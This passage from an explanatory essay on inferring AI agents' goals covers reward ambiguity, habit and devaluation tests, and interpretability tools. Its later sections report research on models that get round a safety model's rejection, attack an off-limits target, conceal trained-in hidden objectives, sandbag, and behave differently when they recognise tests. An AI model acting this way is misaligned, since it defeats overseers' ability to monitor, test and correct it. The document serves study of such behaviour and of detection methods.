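3. For every possible R, some planner produces π. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores R and always outputs π.

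Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Amin and Singh show that watching an agent in enough environments removes experimental ambiguity, but they assume that the agent chooses optimally. Without that assumption, the ambiguity remains however many environments one observes.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

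| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | 0 for everything | It wants nothing, and delivers parcels anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It values each of its movements for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It hates each of its movements and always picks what it hates most |

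Any explanation has to produce the agent's policy π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that program.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Any planner p has a reversed planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R produce π, then −p and −R produce it too, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing the signs takes very little code, so a courier that wants to reach the label and plans well is hardly simpler than one that wants to avoid the label and plans so badly that it always ends up there.

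The last premise is that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. It would also depend on judgements about rationality, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it.

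One weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the reasonable explanation in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a sensible choice seems unlikely to favour the right explanation by much.

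The conjecture is also less convincing for a simple robot than for a person. "Take the shortest path to the label" may be the shortest description of everything a competent courier does, but the absurd explanations can specify π with that same description. They would then be almost as simple as the reasonable explanation, which would at best tie with them.

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with sufficient data, will be enough to infer goals. One proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time, though they consider this extremely difficult in practice. They are more hopeful about starting with a nearly rational planner and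 adjusting it to fit a systematically irrational agent's behaviour.

If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, either will do for prediction, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out about theories in general. This is enough for designers who only want to know where the present robot will take parcels, but the difference matters if they give it a better memory or map. A robot whose goal is to follow the label but which plans badly should then deliver more parcels correctly, while one whose goal is the leftmost door would just get there faster.

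Conflict tests therefore need an assumption about competence. A modest one is that if an agent uses evidence well in one task, it also does so in a similar task. Congruent and single-cue tests can support this but can't prove it. For example, if the courier readily follows a newly moved label in a round lobby, we can reasonably assume that it could also do so in a corridor, and that it goes left there for a reason other than inability.

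### Means that look like ends

An agent may pursue something only because it used to lead to a reward. Suppose some of the labelled doors were locked in training, and a key card hung beside the leftmost door. In a conflict test, the courier goes to the leftmost door, takes the card and continues to the labelled door. A tester who recorded only the first door the courier reached would wrongly conclude that the leftmost door was its goal.

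The test is to supply the end without the means, as Ramanauskas did when he gave the *Minecraft* agent its diamonds. The designers could hand the courier a card at the lift, or leave the labelled door visibly open. If it then goes straight to the label, the card was only a means. If it still makes the detour, the card may have become an end, or the courier may not have learned that an open door needs no card. To find out, they could remove all the cards and see whether it goes through an open door.

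This last possibility is common in trained agents because developers usually stop updating an agent's network before they test it. Unless the agent has some form of memory, it then can't learn from experience during the test that a means has stopped working. Such an agent can respond to the change only if the change is visible in its current input and it learned in training what that input means.

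The surplus keys in Keys and Chests raise the same question, as do the shields that Shah's agents kept collecting after the monsters had gone. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post about the shield game, lists three objectives that might each work in training: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields, one for each monster, and then apples. The agent's behaviour best fits the first. But the agent had trained in short games full of monsters, so it had little chance to learn that shields could become useless.

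The same post describes an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best strategy was to keep seven or eight alive. Early in training, the agent chopped trees no matter how few were left, but later it chopped only when more than six remained. Someone who saw the later agent leave a tree alone could wrongly conclude that it valued standing trees for their own sake, rather than as a way to have more to chop.

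The experimenter could check by making the trees grow back at a fixed rate while the agent continued to learn. If the agent was sparing trees only to have more to chop later, it should start chopping freely again. Further training would eventually remove a real attachment to trees too, since sparing them would now reduce the agent's reward. A quick change would therefore be better evidence than a slow one.

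### Habits that look like goals

An agent can also repeat an action that once earned a reward without acting for the sake of any outcome. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used with rats in 1981. In the basic procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food less attractive without letting the rat press for it. One method is to feed the rat until it is full. Another is to follow free food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
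3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing it now produces nothing. The experimenter compares its presses with those of rats that still like the food.

As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a rat that presses to get the food should now press less. A rat that presses out of habit should continue, because nothing has made pressing itself unpleasant. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), extensively trained animals often do continue.

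An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why the final test must provide no feedback. Rats learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. Lithium chloride then made some of them averse to the sugar pellets they had been earning. When pressing produced nothing, these rats still mostly chose the correct lever and pressed as often as the others, but they pressed less than the others once pressing produced pellets again. If the experimenters had delivered pellets from the start, the unwanted pellets would have discouraged pressing directly, and the rats would have looked goal-directed. The later session with pellets was still useful because it confirmed that the rats no longer wanted them.

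These rats chose the lever that matched each signal, just as an agent pursuing food would, but their pressing did not depend on whether they wanted the food. Accurate choices in a cue-conflict test may therefore suggest a goal that the agent is not pursuing.

Training length is not a reliable substitute for the test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through very long training. The type of reward and its schedule may matter, but the evidence can be weaker than it looks. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, devaluation significantly reduced pressing in two groups of rats but not in a third, which had trained with a different combination of reward and schedule. But direct comparisons between the groups found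 no significant difference.

A subject can also fail the test through ignorance. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned which responses to give as successfully as healthy volunteers. When the experimenters said that some outcomes had become worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the volunteers did. Gillan and colleagues attributed this to weak goal-directed control and overreliance on habit. But the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, and someone who doesn't know this can't tell which response to stop.

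### Devaluation for trained agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the test for AI agents. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent then chooses without feedback, and the experimenter checks whether it knows which response earns which outcome.

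Suppose the courier robot has learned to take parcels to a blue label and letters to a green one, and its designers want to devalue the blue label. With learning switched on, they place the robot directly in front of a blue-labelled door and let it hand over parcels there without reward. Then they switch learning off and start the robot from the lift. If it is goal-directed, it should stop making the trip to the blue label but still make the trip to the green one. If it stops making both trips, the extra training has probably disrupted its behaviour in general. If it still makes both, the trips may be habits, but the designers should first check that the devaluation worked by placing the robot at the blue-labelled door again.

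If the robot can see the label from the lift, it may change its route because the extra training taught it to turn away from anything blue, even if it did not foresee where the route led. Hiding the labels until the last corner would rule out this explanation.

Passing the test doesn't show that an agent plans its route step by step. It may store a successor representation, a table M of how much each situation tends to lead to each later one. The value of a situation s is then

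V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over the later situations s′.

If the reward R at one door falls to zero, the values of all the routes to that door fall immediately, without any planning. But if a builder swaps two corridors, M is out of date, and the agent will take the wrong corridor until it has relearned M. *Predictive representations* notes that the early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so they could not distinguish this method from planning. The courier's designers need to test changes to both the rewards and the corridors to predict what the robot will do after a refurbishment.

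The designers could tell a language model that the scanner beside the leftmost door no longer records anything. However, the model has probably read about habits and devaluation, and may respond in the way those texts describe. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend comparing the model with a copy that has read a description of the training but has not gone through it. If that copy makes the same choices, the result is not good evidence that training created a habit.

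### One winner, several goals

An agent may pursue different goals in different situations. Suppose the courier follows the label in 95% of conflict tests in empty corridors, but in only 15% when people are present. If half the tests include people, the average is 55%. A tester might then report a weak preference for the label, although the courier has a strong preference for it in empty corridors and a strong preference against it around people.

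A choice model with a single score for the label would leave 0.99 bits of uncertainty about each choice, almost as much as a coin toss. A model with a separate score for each situation would leave an average of 0.45 bits. Testers can find such differences in choices between situations by varying the lighting, the load, the number of people and anything else that might matter, and recording these conditions for every run. With enough variables, some difference will appear by chance, so testers should confirm any they find on new runs.

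The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much the situation can affect a model's choices. In one set of tasks, a second model had just rejected one of Sol's commands as unsafe, and Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs. In another set, Sol met barriers such as an "access denied" error and looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs. Neither figure alone is a good measure of how Sol weighs finishing a task against respecting a restriction.

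But a single goal can also produce behaviour that varies with the situation. The tree-chopping agent spared trees in some situations and chopped them in others, and the goal of chopping as many as possible in the long run explains both. Sol may likewise have had one goal, to finish the task unless someone forbade it, and taken a rejection as an order but an error as an obstacle. If so, adding an explicit prohibition to the error message should reduce the 64%.

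The courier may have a single goal too, such as reaching the label without bumping into anyone. The designers could test this by having people stand only on the route to the leftmost door. A robot that avoids people would then go to the label, while one that switches to the leftmost door whenever people are present would still go left.

### Tests that a model recognises

A language model may choose differently because it recognises that it is being tested, and an artificial conflict is a strong sign of a test. In real work, for example, a message about replacing the model rarely arrives just as the model gains the power to hide it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios of this general kind, whether models recognised the test depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was.

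Models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. For each of the three companies with several models in the comparison, the newest model did best.

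These scores depend partly on the method. Questions chosen because they worked well with one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Some models' writing also looked more test-like than others', so the choice of ordinary transcripts could change the ranking.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted, and a model that notices a test may not mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. Someone counting only these mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

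Mentions are often rare in other studies too. In an experiment on preference cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the mention rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Some mentions are false alarms. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that someone might be evaluating it in 13.5% of runs on agentic-misalignment scenarios, but also in 9.5% of real conversations with users. Measurements of internal activity can give higher figures. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

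The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all of them. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), making models more or less aware of a test changed how they responded to harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

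However, Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing statements about a test in open-weight models' reasoning changed the models' answers little, if at all. These results are compatible if a model can recognise a test, and act on it, without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that this is possible in models trained to write code differently in evaluations. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, one model's behaviour still differed by 7 percentage points between evaluations and ordinary use, and a second model's by 65 points. Because the researchers trained this behaviour in, the experiment doesn't show how common it is in other models.

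Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most when the test finds no bad behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and lists models recognising evaluations among the limitations of its alignment tests.

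If a model makes no attacks in 100 runs and every run is informative, we can be 95% confident that its true attack rate is below 3%. But if the model recognises 90 of the runs as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only ten are informative, and its attack rate in situations it takes to be real could be as high as 26%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred too often to being in an evaluation.

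Experimenters can make models less likely to recognise a test by building conflicts into plausible tasks, ideally ones adapted from records of real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated recognition, even in capable models. Experimenters can then measure the effect of any remaining recognition by running the same conflict with and without a notice that it is a test. If the notice changes the model's choice, recognition affects the result. If it doesn't, the model may be indifferent to tests or may have already recognised this one, so experimenters also need a version that the model takes to be real.

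| Error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief mistaken for goal | The agent goes where the outcome used to be, and may turn back if it is missing | Show the agent where the outcome is before it chooses |
| Means mistaken for end | The agent collects something that was useful in training, then moves on to something else | Supply the end directly, or make the means visibly unnecessary |
| Habit mistaken for goal | The agent repeats an action accurately even when its outcome has become worthless | Devalue the outcome, test without feedback, and check that the agent knows which action earns it |
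| Several goals reported as one | A middling average hides strong and opposite preferences in different situations | Vary the situation deliberately, and check whether a single goal predicts the changes |
| Recognised test | Choices change with how test-like the scenario seems | Use plausible tasks, compare versions with and without a notice, and compare the results with ordinary use |

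## What can measurements inside the network add?

If the courier drives left when the blue label is on the third door, its designers may wonder whether it detected the label. To find out, they can record its activations, the numbers its network computes between receiving a camera image and choosing a movement. If those numbers contain the label's position, the robot can detect the label. But that information may have no effect on what the robot does.

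### Reading a feature and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total indicates a feature, such as the label's position. Suppose one of the courier's activations, *a*, gives the position of the label, another, *b*, gives the position of the leftmost door, and the rest of the network uses only *b* to steer. A probe can recover the label's position perfectly from *a*, although *a* plays no part in the robot's choice of door. The designers can discover this by changing each activation separately, because only a change to *b* sends the robot to a different door.

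Real networks also contain information that they don't act on. Image classifiers that relied on texture still contained readable information about shape, and the CoinRun agent ran through the wall where its value estimate peaked. Belinkov (2021) describes this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of probing in *Probing Classifiers*.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) checks whether a language model uses a feature by erasing it. The experimenter trains a probe to detect the feature, removes what the probe reads from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until they can no longer detect the feature. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, each round replaces *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. The experimenter then measures how much the model's predictions change. The paper tested grammatical properties such as parts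 of speech and found that a probe's high accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

Another method, activation patching, copies some activations from one run of the network into another. To do a cue-conflict test inside the network, the courier's designers could run it on a corridor with the label on the first door, but insert the activations for the label's position from a corridor with the label on the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that erasing a feature tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while patching tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

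Both methods can go wrong in ways that resemble the problems with altered photographs. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) cites earlier findings that a model could sometimes recover supposedly erased information, and that much of an intervention's effect could come from damage to related features. For example, if the label is always on the leftmost door in the data, erasing information about the label's position will tend to erase information about the leftmost door's position, and vice versa.

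### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used interventions to study one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

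They first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They used 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

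Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. A mouse that always valued both places but avoided long walks would also go to the cheese more often when it was near. But such a mouse should care only about the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. The straight-line distance from the decision square helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so seeing cheese close by seems to have its own effect.

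They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, they found 11 channels in which high values marked the cheese's location.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a baseline for the effect of whatever else the channels convey, so the much higher 40% is evidence that they affect the mouse's choice mainly through the location of the cheese.

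The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. When they set one of the 256 values in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. But they could not send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

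These edits give much stronger evidence than a probe does that the cheese's location helps determine where the mouse goes. But they may change only the network's information about where the cheese is, not what it does with that information. Similarly, the courier's designers could redirect a label-seeking robot by moving the label, without changing its goal. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, and the effect was often the same as preventing the network from detecting it. The channels may therefore supply the cheese's location, while the preference for cheese over the corner lies elsewhere in the network.

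The results for the other goal, the top right corner, are less clear. The researchers computed a similar difference by changing how high the corner was. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to, and they do not explain why.

### Testing a truth probe

Probes need conflict tests too. If the courier's designers train a probe for the label's position using only the training corridors, it may learn the position of the leftmost door instead, and it would still score perfectly until someone moved the label.

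A probe that seems to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true has the same problem. True statements are often also the more probable ones, and the ones that the speaker would be expected to make. The probe could have learned any of these features:

| Statement | True? | Probable wording? | Would the speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An astronomer: "The Earth is round." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
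| An astronomer: "The Earth is a cube." | No | No | No |
| An astronomer: "Our planet bulges a little at the waist." | Yes | No | Yes |
| A flat-earther: "Our planet has the form of a dinner plate." | No | No | Yes |

A probe trained on statements like the first two could be detecting any of the three properties in the columns. The third statement distinguishes a probe for probability from probes for the other two properties, and the fourth distinguishes a probe for truth from a probe for what the speaker would say.

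*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes two kinds of data that separate truth from probability. The first is text that makes no factual claim and ends with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely continuation, as ranked by the language model LLaMA-13B. A probe for probability should separate these endings easily, while a probe for truth should not. The second is a set of factual statements in which the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones. For instance, a model might give "France" a high probability after "Paris is not in" because the two names often appear together, although "France" would make the sentence false. The paper uses both kinds of data to argue that the models it tests represent more than the probability of the text.

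A probe could still have learned other cues. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, so a probe that works on familiar statements may fail on unusual ones. Even a probe that passed every conflict test would show only that the model represents truth. An experimenter would still have to change that representation to find out whether the model uses it when answering.

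### Searching for a hidden objective

The cheese channels were easier to find because the researchers already knew that cheese might matter. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a language model's objective without being told what it was. One group trained the objective into the model, and four other teams tried to identify it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to this fictional study, all reward models shared 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to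 act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

The five biases left out of the further training make a useful conflict test. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on the other five, but one that aimed for high scores from reward models would.

Between them, the four teams could use behavioural tests, tools for examining the network, and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. With only four teams, the exercise can't show precisely how much the tools for examining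 the network contributed.

Bricken and colleagues later repeated the investigation with language-model agents instead of people. They gave some agents a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed if the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, but failed if its training data lacked the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way of searching the training data.

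*Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. For a model trained to have the 52 biases, the words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which point to individual biases, and "AI", which points to what they have in common. The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, but not the training data.

It matters that the teams did not know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise with models that deliberately underperformed. Several internal tools looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming. The paper warns that these results are not strong evidence the tools would have found those models in a blind search.

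### Turning activations into text

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, depends less on the training data. It consists of two language models. The first turns a list of activations, *h*, into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct *h* from that explanation alone. Training rewards both models for keeping the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between *h* and the reconstruction, *ĥ*, as small as possible. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

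Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents used this tool to investigate the model with the hidden objective. Without access to the training data, these agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The explanations did not help them find significantly more of the model's odd habits, but did help them connect the habits to reward models. For example, an agent might get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then find an explanation that mentioned known biases of reward models.

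The tool started with some knowledge of the invented documents, because the researchers had built it from a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. Its success also depended on which part of the network the researchers used. When they trained it on activations from a later part, its explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the tool gave them no benefit. It did help agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the data from the later stages.

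Researchers can also edit the explanations to change the model's behavior. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation of the model's activations at the end of the formula, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and converted the original and edited explanations back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations at that point made it give odd numbers much more often, while adding a random change had less effect.

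This is evidence that the model's information about the reward affected its choice between the request and the score. The experimenters could have learned much the same by changing the formula in the prompt, but the edit also supports the explanation of what the activations contained. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

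The tool may also help detect when models recognise that they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found that the explanations showed signs of this recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. When researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, these signs became less common or stayed at about the same level. But in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the tool detected recognition less often than the model openly mentioned it, apparently because the researchers examined only 50 points in each long response.

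### How reliable are these tools?

The explanations often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were more reliable about a text's general theme than about its details, and that claims they repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about what the text said, by comparing them with the text. Claims about a model's goals can't be checked this way because nobody has a similar record of those goals.

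A good reconstruction does not solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can identify a set of activations while misdescribing what they do. If the blue label is always on the leftmost door, for example, "heading for the label" and "heading for the leftmost door" might allow equally good reconstructions of the courier's activations. Both the explanations and the robot would then need a conflict test.

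Some researchers are trying to make the explanations easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the original text from the activations, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which people can also inspect. Their method recovered the gist of the original up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately. It also notes that a claim can be faithful to the activations, as the paper defines faithfulness, without describing how the model later uses them.

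Internal tools do not always help investigators either. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them to avoid admitting it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another language model write many openings, which the trained model continued as plain text.

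Tools that used the models' activations did worse than this, and how much they helped depended on how the models had been trained. For models trained on descriptions of the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sometimes a tool revealed a relevant clue, but the investigating agent did not form the right hypothesis from it. A more capable agent might have used the same tools better. But the researchers had deliberately trained narrow behaviours into the models, and these may be easier to find inside a network than objectives that develop during ordinary training.

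In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team was putting more effort into uses of these tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026, its researchers were still using independent methods to check what its explanations suggested before fully trusting them.
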